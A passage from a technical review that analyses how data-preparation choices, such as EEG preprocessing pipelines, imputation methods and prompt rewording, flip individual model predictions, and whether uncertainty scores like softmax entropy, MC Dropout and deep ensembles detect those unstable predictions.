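| BCI-IV-2a | Four imagined movements | 42.4% | 37.6% | 25% |
| SEED-IV | Four emotions | 35.8% | 31.9% | 25% |
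| PhysionetMI | Four imagined movements | 21.7% | 57.7% | 25% |
| P300 | Target or non-target | 2.6% | 83.4% | 83.3% |

The low flip rate on the P300 dataset is weak evidence that the network has learned something robust, since the last two columns suggest it may have learned very little. MOABB lists 1,440 non-target and 288 target flashes per person for this dataset, so a network that always answered "non-target" would be right 83.3% of the time and have a flip rate of zero. The trained network's accuracy was barely different, at 83.4%. On the second P300 dataset, the network's accuracy was 84.1%, and the class counts in MOABB again give 83.3% for a constant answer.

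At the other end of the table, SEED-IV has many flips and an accuracy only seven points above guessing. When a network is close to guessing, small changes to the input can easily change its guess. These flips are real, and anyone using the network should know about them, but nobody should have relied on its predictions anyway.

PhysionetMI is the most persuasive case because the network's accuracy there is more than twice chance (assuming all four movements are used), yet more than a fifth of its predictions still depend on how the data is cleaned.

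The average accuracy on BCI-IV-2a, 37.6%, is low by the standards of the field. *ATCNet-CIAM for Multi-Session Motor Imagery EEG Signal Classification*, a 2026 paper on a newer network, reports 86.3% on the same dataset, but in an easier setting where the network trains and tests on the same person. *Uncertainty Quantification for cross-subject Motor Imagery classification* (Manivannan, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) is a fairer comparison because it tests each network on a person missing from its training data. Its single network reached 55.5%. Part of the gap is probably due to averaging, because the 37.6% includes every pipeline in the study, even those that suit the network badly.

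Hou and colleagues repeated the test with ShallowNet, another small convolutional network, to check whether the flips were peculiar to EEGNet. The flip rates were 47.8% on BCI-IV-2a, 22.7% on PhysionetMI and 37.5% on SEED-IV, all within six percentage points of EEGNet's. They conclude that the flip rate reflects variability in the data and not a quirk of the architecture. The check does rule out a quirk of EEGNet, but both networks were trained on a single pipeline and then received inputs prepared in 127 other ways. Any difficulty with unfamiliar inputs would affect both networks, and could produce similar flip rates even if the recordings themselves were not ambiguous.

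### Which steps matter

With all 128 combinations tested, it is possible to work out exactly how much each step contributes to accuracy. Write $s_k = +1$ if step $k$ has one setting and $s_k = -1$ if it has the other. The accuracy of a pipeline is then

$$\mathrm{acc}(s) = a_0 + \sum_k a_k s_k + \sum_{j<k} a_{jk} s_j s_k + \dots$$

Here $a_0$ is the average accuracy, and $a_k$ is half the average difference that step $k$ makes. The remaining terms are interactions, which measure how much the effect of one step depends on the settings of others. This Walsh–Hadamard decomposition has 128 coefficients for 128 pipelines, so it fits the results exactly. The squares of all the coefficients except $a_0$ add up to the variance in accuracy between pipelines.

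Hou and colleagues describe the result as nearly additive, meaning that interactions are small. A team can therefore tune one step at a time instead of trying every combination. This approach came within 2.5% of the best pipeline's accuracy on all six datasets.

The effects of preparation choices are "nearly additive" in absolute terms, with interactions of at most 0.2%, but on SEED-IV interactions made up as much as 54% of the variance between pipelines. Both figures can be right only if the pipelines there hardly differ in accuracy. Yet 35.8% of the predictions on SEED-IV flip. Trials that go from right to wrong are largely offset by trials that go from wrong to right, and others go from one wrong answer to another, so average accuracy barely changes. A team that compared pipelines by accuracy alone would conclude that the choice made little difference. The decomposition doesn't show the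 flips either, because it describes only average accuracy.

The important steps also differ from task to task. Ranking the seven steps by importance gives similar orders for Sleep-EDF and P300, with a rank correlation of 0.82, but the order for BCI-IV-2a is almost unrelated to either (−0.21 and 0.21). Some steps raise accuracy on one task and lower it on another. For example, artifact subspace reconstruction slightly raises accuracy on BCI-IV-2a and lowers it on Sleep-EDF.

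Of the seven choices, the high-pass filter has the largest effect on both Sleep-EDF and P300. Moving the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.5 Hz lowers performance by 4.8 percentage points on Sleep-EDF and 2.8 on P300. The same choice can hardly matter on BCI-IV-2a, the dataset with the highest flip rate, because almost nothing below 0.5 Hz is left to remove. As Manivannan and colleagues note, the published recordings had already been through a filter that starts at 0.5 Hz. The 128 pipelines are therefore closer to 64 distinct ones on that dataset.

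### Are the pipelines equally valid?

The study's argument depends on the pipelines being reasonable alternatives. Hou and colleagues call them an example of many "equally valid" choices that lead to different predictions. If half the pipelines were plainly bad choices for the network, the flips would be much less surprising, because we would expect badly prepared input to change its predictions.

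The study's figures allow a check on three datasets. They include the average accuracy of all 128 pipelines and of the better half, ranked by accuracy on the test data, so we can calculate the average of the other half.

| Dataset | All 128 pipelines | Better 64 | Other 64 (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCI-IV-2a | 37.6% | 48.0% | 27.2% |
| Sleep-EDF | 85.6% | 88.4% | 82.8% |
| P300 | 83.4% | 84.8% | 82.0% |

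On Sleep-EDF, both halves are usable. On BCI-IV-2a, accuracy in the worse half is close to the 25% that guessing would give. A developer who tried one of those 64 pipelines with this network would see that it had failed and use another.

The study also gives the average accuracy of the top quarter and the top three quarters of pipelines. On BCI-IV-2a, the four quarters average about 49%, 47%, 28% and 27%, from best to worst. Accuracy hardly falls within either half but drops by almost 20 points between the second and third quarters, as one would expect if a single two-way choice decided whether the network worked, because each setting of such a choice covers exactly half the pipelines (64). A single choice does seem to account for the split on P300, where the halves differ by 2.8 points, the same as the effect of the high-pass filter.

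The study identifies epoch rejection as the dominant step on BCI-IV-2a, which makes it the obvious candidate for explaining a difference between test pipelines on that dataset. Hou and colleagues suggest that it matters there because removing outlying trials changes the training data. But this does not explain a difference between test pipelines, because they are applied after the network has been trained.

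Epoch rejection is also hard to include in a count of flips, because a rejected trial normally leaves no input to classify. The study uses the method from *Autoreject* (Jas, Engemann and colleagues, 2016), which automatically sets thresholds for extreme values and then repairs or rejects the bad trials. Counting flips requires an answer under every pipeline, so for rejected trials the count depends on what the network receives instead. A brain-computer interface in daily use would face the same problem and might reasonably give no answer.

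The 64 bad pipelines could account for most of the 42.4% flip rate. If predictions are spread evenly over the four classes, a prediction unrelated to the anchor's would differ from it 75% of the time. If that were true of every prediction in the worse half, those pipelines would contribute 37.5 of the 42.4 points, and the flip rate in the better half would be only about 10%. This estimate is rough, because it assumes that the anchor is in the better half, which is likely since the network trained on it, and because predictions can be nearly useless without being completely unrelated to the anchor's. Still, it suggests that 42.4% may considerably overstate how often predictions would change if a laboratory switched between two pipelines that both worked.

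The same calculation isn't possible for PhysionetMI, because the study gives the breakdown for only three datasets. The 21.7% there may be spread over many reasonable pipelines or concentrated in a few bad ones. Computing the flip rate only for pipelines whose accuracy is within a few points of the best would distinguish these two cases.

### Ambiguous recordings or unfamiliar inputs

Even a pipeline that works well in general may differ from those the network was trained on, and EEG is an unusually clear example of how large the effect of this mismatch can be.

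Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Robustness, Interpretability and Expressiveness of EEG Foundation Models* (unrelated to the retinal benchmark with a similar title), trained EEG networks on clean data and damaged the recordings only at test time. In one experiment, each channel had a 50% chance of being replaced with zeros. This lowered the balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) of BrainOmni, a large pretrained network, by 12.8 percentage points. When they instead removed those channels from the input, which some of the networks allow, the loss shrank to 2.4 points. For another network, NeuroRVQ, it shrank from 11.9 to 4.8 points.

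Both versions remove the same channels, so the network has the same information in each. They differ in whether a removed channel appears as a row of zeros or is left out, which is a data-preparation choice much like choosing how to fill in a missing lactate value. Most of BrainOmni's drop in accuracy came from that choice, not from the missing brain signals. The study measured average accuracy and did not count flips, but a 10-point difference in accuracy very likely involved many changed predictions.

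Some of the flips that Hou and colleagues counted could have a similar cause. Their anchor pipeline has one setting for each step, so a network might be tested on signals processed with artifact subspace reconstruction, for example, after training only on signals without it. Retraining the network for each pipeline avoids this mismatch. Other EEG comparisons have done this, including *The more, the better?* (2024), which used 4,800 training runs.

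### Scoring each trial

A flip rate describes a whole dataset. To find out which individual trials are unstable, Hou and colleagues define a score that they call Preprocessing Uncertainty, which is the same as pipeline disagreement. Let $r$ be the raw recording of one trial, $P$ a pipeline, $P(r)$ the recording prepared with it, and $f$ the trained network's predicted class. Then

$$\text{disagreement}(r) = 1 - \max_c \frac{1}{128}\sum_{P} \mathbb{1}\big[f(P(r)) = c\big]$$

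The sum counts how many pipelines lead to class $c$. If all 128 lead to "left hand", the disagreement is zero. If 96 lead to "left hand" and 32 to "right hand", it is 0.25. With four classes, the maximum is 0.75, which occurs when the pipelines are split evenly among them.

Disagreement compares the pipelines' predictions with the majority prediction, whereas a trial's own flip rate compares them with the anchor's. If the anchor is one of the 32 pipelines that lead to "right hand", three quarters of the pipelines give a different answer from the anchor, but the disagreement is still 0.25. Disagreement also ignores probabilities, so a change from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as much as a change from 0.95 to 0.05.

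Computing it requires no further training, but it means preparing each recording 128 times, and some cleaning steps take far longer than a pass through a small network.

### Does confidence pick out the unstable trials?

Hou and colleagues compared disagreement with softmax entropy and MC Dropout on the three datasets with high flip rates. They first measured how well each score identifies errors, using the AUROC for ranking wrong predictions as more uncertain than correct ones.

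| Score | BCI-IV-2a | PhysionetMI | SEED-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline disagreement | 0.548 | 0.712 | 0.528 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.636 | 0.764 | 0.525 |
| MC Dropout | 0.604 | 0.721 | 0.538 |

Disagreement detects errors less well than plain softmax entropy on two of the datasets, despite needing 128 predictions instead of one. On SEED-IV, all three scores are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the differences between them are too small to mean much. A network with 31.9% accuracy gets many of its correct answers by luck, and no score can be expected to identify those.

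The weak result on BCI-IV-2a may have more to do with the pipelines than with the idea. Suppose the 64 bad pipelines made the network answer "feet" for every trial. Any trial that the network also classified as "feet" under the good pipelines would have a disagreement of zero, and every other trial about 0.5. The score would then mostly reflect which class the network had predicted. If the bad pipelines made the network answer at random instead, they would add roughly the same disagreement to every trial. Either way, the trials that are sensitive to a reasonable change in cleaning would be hard to identify.

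Detecting errors is also different from detecting instability. A trial can be wrong under all 128 pipelines. Disagreement is then correctly zero, because the cleaning had nothing to do with the mistake. A low AUROC for errors is therefore no reason to dismiss the disagreement score. Similarly, the good AUROC of softmax entropy on PhysionetMI doesn't show that entropy finds the trials whose predictions flip between pipelines.

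Disagreement between pipelines had a rank correlation of 0.40 with softmax entropy and 0.33 with MC Dropout, averaged over the three datasets. Uncertain predictions tend to be the ones that change with the pipeline, as expected from the geometric argument about decision boundaries, but the tendency is not strong.

If the two scores followed a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.40, the higher-entropy trial in a random pair would also have the higher disagreement about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated scores. Reviewing the tenth of trials with the highest entropy would find about 28% of the tenth with the highest disagreement. About a fifth of the trials in that highest-disagreement tenth would have below-average entropy, so they would look safer than a typical trial. These figures are approximate, because many trials can share the same disagreement and the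 real scores therefore won't follow this distribution exactly.

Entropy is therefore useful for finding unstable trials, but it would miss most of the worst ones. The study's conclusion calls the variability "invisible to standard uncertainty methods", which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.40. At that level, entropy captures part of the ranking but misses a good deal of it. The abstract makes the more careful claim that these methods do not explicitly quantify the variability because they work with a fixed pipeline, which would be true whatever the correlation.

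A moderate correlation also doesn't show that the unexplained part is a stable property of the recordings. Some of it could be noise in either score, and some could come from the bad pipelines on BCI-IV-2a, which would lower the correlation even if entropy tracked sensitivity to reasonable pipelines fairly well. On SEED-IV, the network has learned little, so there isn't much for either score to measure. These two datasets make up two thirds of the weight in the averages of 0.40 and 0.33, which makes those averages a weak basis for a general figure.

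Hou and colleagues also combined disagreement and confidence into one score to test whether disagreement adds useful information. On PhysionetMI, the combined score identified errors with an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.764 for softmax entropy alone. In a hundred random pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction, the combined score would rank about two more pairs correctly. This fits their description of disagreement as complementary to model-based confidence, though the gain is small for 127 extra predictions per trial.

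On BCI-IV-2a the combination did not help. This counts against the paper's reading that instability across pipelines carries information about errors that confidence lacks. If it did, one would expect it to help most where predictions are least stable, and BCI-IV-2a has almost twice the flip rate of PhysionetMI. The 64 bad pipelines could explain the failure, but they would then also have to account for much of the 42.4% flip rate, which would make the study's most striking number less impressive.

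### Deep ensembles

The study lists deep ensembles among the standard uncertainty methods, but its comparison has no results for them. Its evidence on whether model-based uncertainty tracks pipeline disagreement covers only softmax entropy and MC Dropout.

Other work on BCI-IV-2a gives some idea of what an ensemble would have added to the error comparison. Manivannan and colleagues trained ten networks for each ensemble and tested them on people who were not in the training data, using the same minimal cleaning throughout. The ensembles were more accurate than a single network, at 59.1% against 55.5%. But softmax entropy, MC Dropout and the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction identified errors about equally well, each with an AUROC of about 0.67. Mutual information, which measures only the disagreement between the ensemble's members, did slightly worse, at 0.64.

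An ensemble's probabilities are not necessarily more trustworthy either. Suurmeijer, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Motor Imagery BCI*, compared five-network ensembles with single networks on four datasets, using one fixed filter from 7.5 to 30 Hz. On BCI-IV-2a, the ensemble was 72.3% accurate and the single network 71.8%, but the ensemble's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the single network. The researchers found this surprising because ensembles usually have the better reputation.

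Neither result settles whether ensemble disagreement is high for the trials that flip. It might be if many flips come from unfamiliar inputs. An ensemble could then have an advantage, because networks trained from different seeds may handle an unfamiliar input differently even if they agree on familiar ones.

The evidence from EEG on unfamiliar inputs is only mildly encouraging. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one type of imagined movement left out, then checked whether uncertainty was higher for that movement. MC Dropout and deep ensembles were the best of the seven methods they tried, with an AUROC of up to 0.7. For many users, however, the familiar movements could still get higher uncertainty than the unfamiliar one, because ordinary EEG is so variable. A new type of movement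 also differs from a familiar movement whose recording was cleaned differently, and the second might be either easier or harder to detect as unusual.

The missing comparison would take little computing time. Suurmeijer and colleagues trained their five-network ensembles on a laptop in an average of 142 seconds per person. Training a similar ensemble under the anchor pipeline and testing it on the recordings that Hou and colleagues have already prepared in 128 ways would give the correlation directly.

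## What happens when the model is retrained on differently prepared data?

Unfamiliar inputs may have caused some of the flips in Hou and colleagues' fixed-model test, but they can't when each pipeline has its own trained network. If a prediction still changes, the two training runs must have produced different models.

Models retrained on differently prepared data can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individual people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Suppose a bank trains two models that each classify 80% of applicants correctly, but one approves a particular applicant and the other rejects them. The bank can't use overall accuracy to choose between the two answers, so the applicant's result depends on which model the bank happened to keep.

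Most research on predictive multiplicity varies the model and keeps the prepared data fixed. *Data as a Lever* (Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi, 2026) examines how data preparation affects predictive multiplicity.

### Neighbouring datasets

Many preparation choices change only a few records. For example, two imputation methods fill in missing values differently but leave the recorded values unchanged. Ganesh and colleagues call two datasets neighbouring if they have the same size $n$ and differ in $k$ records, where $k$ is much smaller than $n$. This definition suits imputation and the capping of outliers, but not an EEG filter, which changes every recording.

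For each dataset, the "good" models are those whose training loss is no higher than a threshold $\epsilon$. Ambiguity, measured over these models, is the share of test records on which at least two of them predict different classes.

Their theorem covers two datasets that differ in a single record. Let $r_1$ be that record's version in dataset 1 and $r_2$ its version in dataset 2, and suppose every good model finds $r_1$ at least as hard to classify. For any good model $\theta$, the training losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ on the two datasets then satisfy

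$$L_1(\theta) - L_2(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\big[\ell(\theta, r_1) - \ell(\theta, r_2)\big] \ge 0$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one record. A model that meets the threshold on dataset 1 therefore also meets it on dataset 2. Dataset 1 can't have any good models that dataset 2 lacks, so its ambiguity can't be higher. With two equally common classes, and if the best possible models also find $r_1$ at least as hard, the classes overlap at least as much in dataset 1. More overlap therefore goes with less multiplicity.

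Earlier work found the opposite, that noisier tasks have more multiplicity. The results differ because Ganesh and colleagues use the same threshold for a good model on both datasets. They think the threshold should depend on the task, not on data preparation. That makes sense for a hospital with a fixed maximum error rate. But if a team keeps any model that comes close to the best one it has trained, its threshold becomes looser when the data are harder, and the theorem no longer applies.

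For datasets that differ in many records, the result is a conjecture supported by correlations. In experiments on choosing which records to label, the average rank correlation between overlap and ambiguity on an income dataset ranged from −0.44 to −0.84 for logistic regression, but only from −0.01 to −0.41 for random forests. The correlations in the imputation experiments were also negative.

### What the imputation experiment counted

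For imputation, Ganesh and colleagues used New Mexico data for predicting people's income. They deleted random values from the training records, filled the gaps in seven ways and trained 100 models on each version. Five were standard methods, such as filling gaps with the mean, the median or an average over five similar records. The other two, which they designed themselves, choose among the five standard fills for each record with a gap. One keeps the fill that makes a preliminary model least confident, to lower multiplicity, and the other keeps the fill that makes it most confident, to raise multiplicity.

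Ambiguity ranged from 14% to 24%, with little difference in accuracy. The researchers designed their methods to raise or lower ambiguity, so a choice between two ordinary methods, such as the mean and the median, would probably affect it less.

The percentages measure conflict among good models trained on the same filled-in dataset, so they don't count predictions that flip between one imputation method and another. Suppose all the good models predict a high income for someone under one method and a low income under the other. That person's prediction depends entirely on the imputation, but they are in neither the 14% nor the 24%.

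At least 10% of people move between agreement and conflict depending on the choice, although Ganesh and colleagues describe the difference as up to 10% of the population being affected. The share is exactly 10% if everyone in the 14% is also in the 24%, and 38% if the two groups don't overlap.

The size of the gap also depends on how many models count as good. Ambiguity counts a person if even one model's prediction differs from the rest, so a 49-to-1 split counts the same as a 25-to-25 split, and adding models cannot lower it. The researchers chose the strictest threshold that left at least 50 good models for every imputation method. One method might therefore have had 50 good models and another close to 100, which would produce some difference in ambiguity even if typical pairs of models disagreed equally often.

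A deep ensemble measures disagreement among models trained on the same prepared dataset. In this experiment, that kind of disagreement depended on how missing values had been filled in. A team could make its models agree more by choosing the values that made examples hardest for a preliminary model to classify, but that agreement would be a poor reason to trust the predictions.

All the missing values were in the training data. The experiment therefore doesn't cover a patient whose own record has a gap.

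### Predictions that hold for every possible dataset

Database researchers had long studied a stricter question, whether an answer stays the same no matter how someone fills in a table's missing values. They call each complete version of the table a possible world. Karlaš, Li and colleagues (2020) brought the idea to machine learning in *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information*. They define a prediction as certain if the models trained on all the possible worlds agree on it.

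In a small example, the training set has three patients, one with no current lactate value. The classifier gives each new patient the diagnosis of the training patient with the closest lactate value.

| Training patient | Lactate | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | No sepsis |
| B | 5.0 | Sepsis |
| C | Missing: 3.0 (average of A and B) or 4.0 (last measurement) | No sepsis |

Suppose a new patient has a lactate of 4.2. If C's missing lactate is filled with 4.0, C is the closest, 0.2 away, and the prediction is no sepsis. If it is filled with 3.0, C is 1.2 away and B only 0.8, so the prediction changes to sepsis. For a new patient with a lactate of 1.5, A is the closest with either value, so the prediction of no sepsis is certain.

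Neither new patient has a missing value, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain the change. Random seeds can't explain it either, because this classifier has no random starting weights. Repeating the training under one of the two fills would produce an "ensemble" whose members give identical predictions for both patients, including the one whose diagnosis depends on the fill.

With more gaps, trying every world soon becomes impossible. A training set of 100 records with five candidate versions each has $5^{100}$ possible worlds, or about $8 \times 10^{69}$. Karlaš and colleagues avoid trying them all for nearest-neighbour classifiers. With two classes, the running time of their check grows only with the total number of candidate versions, which is 500 here.

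A shortcut is possible because each training record's distance from the new patient depends only on that record. We can check whether any world leads to a prediction of sepsis by giving every sepsis record its closest candidate version and every other record its farthest. If the model doesn't predict sepsis in that world, it won't in any other. Karlaš and colleagues also show how to count efficiently how many worlds lead to each prediction, which is more informative than a yes or no. In the example, one world leads to each diagnosis for the patient with a lactate of 4.2.

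The guarantee holds only if the true value is among the candidates, the training labels are correct, and the new record is complete. A hospital that considered only 3.0 and 4.0 for patient C would have no guarantee if the true value were 4.9.

In one extension of this idea, *Certain and Approximately Certain Models for Statistical Learning*, Zhen, Aryal and colleagues (2024) look for a single model that is optimal however the missing values are filled in. One of their examples is a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin. If a record with a missing value stays outside the margin whatever that value is, the missing value doesn't affect the boundary. They give exact conditions under which such a model exists for linear regression and several support vector machines, but only necessary conditions in special cases for deep networks. They acknowledge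 that such models may not exist often.

*When Imputation Changes the Nearest Neighbor* (2026) deals instead with gaps in the new record, as in the sepsis patient's case. It certifies which complete sensor recording in a collection is most similar to an incomplete one. This is search rather than classification, but a nearest-neighbour classifier relies on the same comparison.

### Prediction ranges for linear models

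In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) consider every version of a dataset that might have existed if its errors and biases had been different. In their example, a company uses its current salaries to train a model that sets pay for new employees, and the model predicts $73,000 for one recruit. If discrimination may have lowered each woman's recorded salary by up to $10,000, models trained on the possible corrected datasets predict between $68,000 and $83,000 for the same recruit.

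They can calculate the effect of wrong labels exactly for linear models. In least-squares regression, with training features $X$ and labels $y$, the prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$\hat y = x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y = \sum_i z_i y_i$$

The weights $z_i$ depend only on the features, so each label contributes separately to the prediction. The worst case for $k$ wrong labels comes from changing the $k$ labels that move the prediction furthest. Suppose a two-class prediction is 0.30, the class changes below zero, and the four most damaging label changes would lower the prediction by 0.12, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05. Three wrong labels can't change the class because they lower the prediction by at most 0.29, but four can because they lower it by up to 0.34.

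If 1% of the training labels may be wrong, 49.3% of test predictions in an income dataset and 38.7% in a mortgage dataset could change. These figures assume the worst case, in which the errors fall where they most affect each prediction, and random errors would change far fewer predictions.

The results also depend heavily on which errors the analyst considers plausible. When any 12% of the income labels could be wrong, every test prediction could change. When the only possible errors were White people wrongly recorded as having a high income, more than 60% of predictions would stay the same at that error rate.

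Meyer and colleagues treat preprocessing as part of the fixed learning algorithm, so their formal setup varies only the dataset. But an analyst can still treat the data produced by each preparation choice as an alternative dataset. Rules for handling chest X-ray labels marked "uncertain" naturally suit this approach because they change only the labels.

Missing features are harder to analyse because they also affect the weights $z_i$. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) handles them by replacing each uncertain number with an expression. Patient C's lactate, for example, becomes $3.5 + 0.5e$, where $e$ can be anything from −1 to 1. Training with these expressions covers all the possible datasets at once.

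The expressions would become unmanageably large during training, so Zhu and colleagues keep replacing them with simpler ones that cover at least the same values. The resulting range for each prediction always contains the true range, so a narrow one proves that the prediction is stable. It may also be wider than the true range, so a prediction with a wide range may still be stable. When they made car weights uncertain in a model of fuel consumption, they could certify fewer predictions as stable than with uncertain labels, mainly because the approximation was looser. The method applies to ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, and they describe extending it to other models as challenging.

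| Work | What can vary | Models | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karlaš and colleagues | Features of training records | Nearest neighbour | Whether all worlds agree, and how many support each class |
| Zhen and colleagues | Missing training values | Linear regression, some support vector machines | Whether one model is optimal for every fill |
| Meyer and colleagues | Training labels | Linear regression, also used to classify | The exact range of each prediction |
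| Zhu and colleagues | Features and labels | Ridge regression | A range that contains the true one |

Meyer and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both point out that standard uncertainty methods, including ensembles, leave out systematic problems with the data. But neither paper tests whether an ensemble's disagreement is high for the predictions with wide ranges.

### EEG networks retrained for each pipeline

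None of these methods gives such guarantees for deep networks, so the practical option is to train networks on each of a limited number of pipelines, as two large EEG studies have done.

Kessler, Enge and Skeide (2024), in *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance*, prepared recordings from 40 people with 2,592 preprocessing pipelines. They covered seven two-class tasks, such as telling from the EEG whether someone had just pressed a correct or an incorrect button. They trained EEGNet separately for each person, task and pipeline, with five splits into training and test data, for a total of about 3.6 million training runs. The median accuracy over pipelines ranged from about 57% on the hardest task to 85% on the easiest.

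Removing signals from eye movements and muscles generally lowered accuracy, partly because these signals can help identify the correct answer. In one task, people searched for a target on the left or right of a screen, and the network had to identify the side. People tend to look towards the target, so their eye movements indicate the side, and removing those signals reduced accuracy considerably. Similarly, removing muscle signals made it harder to tell left-hand from right-hand button presses.

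Changing the pipeline can therefore change what a network learns to use. One network might rely largely on eye movements and another on brain activity. If someone noticed the target without moving their eyes, the two networks could disagree, and either could give its prediction high confidence. Kessler and colleagues didn't compare predictions for individual trials, so we don't know how often this happens.

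The filtering results also suggest that retraining matters. In Hou and colleagues' fixed-model test, raising the high-pass cut-off from 0.1 to 0.5 Hz lowered accuracy on a P300 dataset. Kessler and colleagues got their best results with a cut-off of around 0.5 Hz, and one of their tasks also used the P300 response. If Hou and colleagues trained their network on data filtered at 0.1 Hz, the mismatch between training and test data could explain the drop in accuracy. The two studies also used different recordings and tasks, so this is only one possible explanation.

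The other study, *The more, the better?*, compared four pipelines: nearly raw data, basic filtering, and two that also removed artefacts. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues trained four kinds of network on six tasks, with 50 splits of the participants for each combination, and tested them only on people who were not in the training data. EEGNet's median balanced accuracy at detecting Parkinson's disease was about 50% on nearly raw data, no better than guessing, and about 67% with one of the artefact-removing pipelines. For distinguishing open from closed eyes, it rose from about 80% on nearly raw data to almost 100% with basic filtering.

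Basic filtering had the best average rank for all four networks, but the differences between pipelines across tasks were statistically significant for only one network. For EEGNet, the differences between pipelines were not significant on the sleep deprivation and psychosis tasks, but its predictions may still have varied with the pipeline.

Accuracy puts only loose limits on how many predictions differ. With two classes, two networks disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, and these add up to no more than 1, the share of inputs on which they disagree satisfies

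$$|e_1 - e_2| \;\le\; \text{disagreement} \;\le\; e_1 + e_2$$

Two networks that are both 67% accurate could agree on every input or disagree on 66% of them. Accuracy tightly limits how much two networks can disagree only when at least one is almost perfect. For example, a network with 80% accuracy disagrees with a perfect one on exactly 20% of inputs. Studies that report only accuracy are therefore least informative about disagreement when pipelines are equally accurate but make many errors, which is also when predictive multiplicity can be greatest.

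### Why the missing comparison needs a seed-only control

None of the retraining studies described here compares the disagreement between pipelines on each input with a deep ensemble's uncertainty. The two EEG studies measured accuracy. The sepsis study by Siddappa and colleagues compared which patients were flagged, but it used boosted trees and a single seed. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) compared how imputation methods affect explanations of a model, such as which features appear important, not individual predictions.

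Comparing networks trained on differently prepared data could easily give the wrong answer if each network also has its own random seed. Suppose an experiment trains one such network per pipeline, counts the disagreements on each input, and correlates the counts with an ensemble's uncertainty. Even if the pipelines were identical, the networks would disagree on some inputs because of their seeds. An ensemble's uncertainty also reflects seed variation, so the correlation would be high, and the researchers might conclude that ensembles capture variation from data preparation when there was none.

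Using the same seed for every network, as Del Pup and colleagues did, doesn't separate the effect of the pipeline from the variation between seeds. Two networks that start from identical weights can still reach different solutions because their training data differ slightly. Changing the pipeline may therefore flip a prediction that changing the seed would also have flipped.

A seed-only control measures how much networks disagree when they share one pipeline and differ only in their seeds. If two such networks disagree on 10% of patients and two networks from different pipelines disagree on 12%, changing the pipeline has added little to the overall rate. If the networks from different pipelines disagree on 30%, the change has added a lot. Researchers have to measure this baseline for each task because the effect of the seed can vary widely, as it did across Lockfisch and colleagues' medical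 image networks.

When data preparation involves randomness, the control needs to repeat the preparation too. Kessler and colleagues found that autoreject, which repairs or removes bad stretches of EEG, discards quite different numbers of trials depending on its random seed. Running the same pipeline twice can therefore produce two different training sets. A control that reuses one saved copy of the prepared data will miss this variation, and the comparison will wrongly count it as an effect of the choice of pipeline.

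## Do confidence scores single out unstable answers in language and image models?

A hospital that uses a language model to search patient notes has to write an instruction, choose which parts of the record to include and list the permitted answers. Prompt wording and option order are data-preparation choices, like the filter applied to a brain recording. The deployer picks from several reasonable versions, and the answer may depend on the pick. Rewriting the instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so asking one model the same question through several prompts is a fixed-model test.

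*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues, 2026) describes how much prompts vary in practice. The same clinical model may run with a vendor's default prompt, a hospital's own template, or a local team's edits to improve its output. A model whose confidence is well calibrated under one of these prompts may be erratic under another.

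Some experiments on unstable answers change something other than data preparation. Typing errors are noise in the input, because no deployer chooses them. Removing the right answer from a list of options changes the task, so the model should answer differently. These experiments can still show whether confidence scores identify unstable answers, but they are weaker evidence about preparation choices.

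### Rewording the prompt

Kolbeinsson and colleagues used three tasks. Two come from MedAlign, a collection of instructions that doctors wrote about electronic health records. In one, the model decides whether a patient's chart supports an instruction, and in the other, whether a response to the instruction is correct. In the third, the model reads neurology notes and picks one of six labels for the documented type of multiple sclerosis. The samples are small, with at most 200 examples for judging responses and at most 100 for each of the other tasks. A language model wrote three paraphrases of each prompt, and the flip rate was measured relative to the original prompt.

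With prompts tuned for accuracy, flip rates ranged from 7.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the multiple sclerosis notes to 45.3% for GPT-OSS-20B on judging responses. The higher rate is close to the 50% that random guessing would produce on a two-answer question, and the model's accuracy there was only 58%. But accuracy is a poor guide to stability, since prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates for Llama 3 70B.

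Kolbeinsson and colleagues compared the margin between the two most probable answers from MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, with each example's flip rate. Examples that never flipped mostly had margins close to 1. Across all examples, the rank correlation between margin and stability was 0.204, with a p-value of 0.056. This is weak support for their conclusion that certainty alone is not a reliable proxy for stability, though the conclusion may well be true. The p-value implies a 95% interval from about zero to 0.4, and the upper end matches the average correlation between entropy and pipeline disagreement in the EEG study.

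The coefficient also understates how well the margin ranks examples. With three paraphrases, an example's flip rate can take only four values, and most examples probably share the value zero. If a tenth of the examples flipped and all of them had the lowest margins, the rank correlation would be only about 0.52. A correlation of 0.204 corresponds to an AUROC for picking out the unstable examples of about 0.70 if a tenth of the examples flipped, or about 0.63 if three tenths did.

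The researchers also set out to compare flip rates with the size of each example's conformal set, a set of labels that should contain the true one for 90% of inputs. A larger set means more uncertainty. They report that the sets contained the true label for about 90% to 97% of inputs and that set sizes differed greatly between models, but they give no figures comparing stable with unstable examples. On a two-answer task, the comparison would be coarse anyway, because a set can hold at most two labels.

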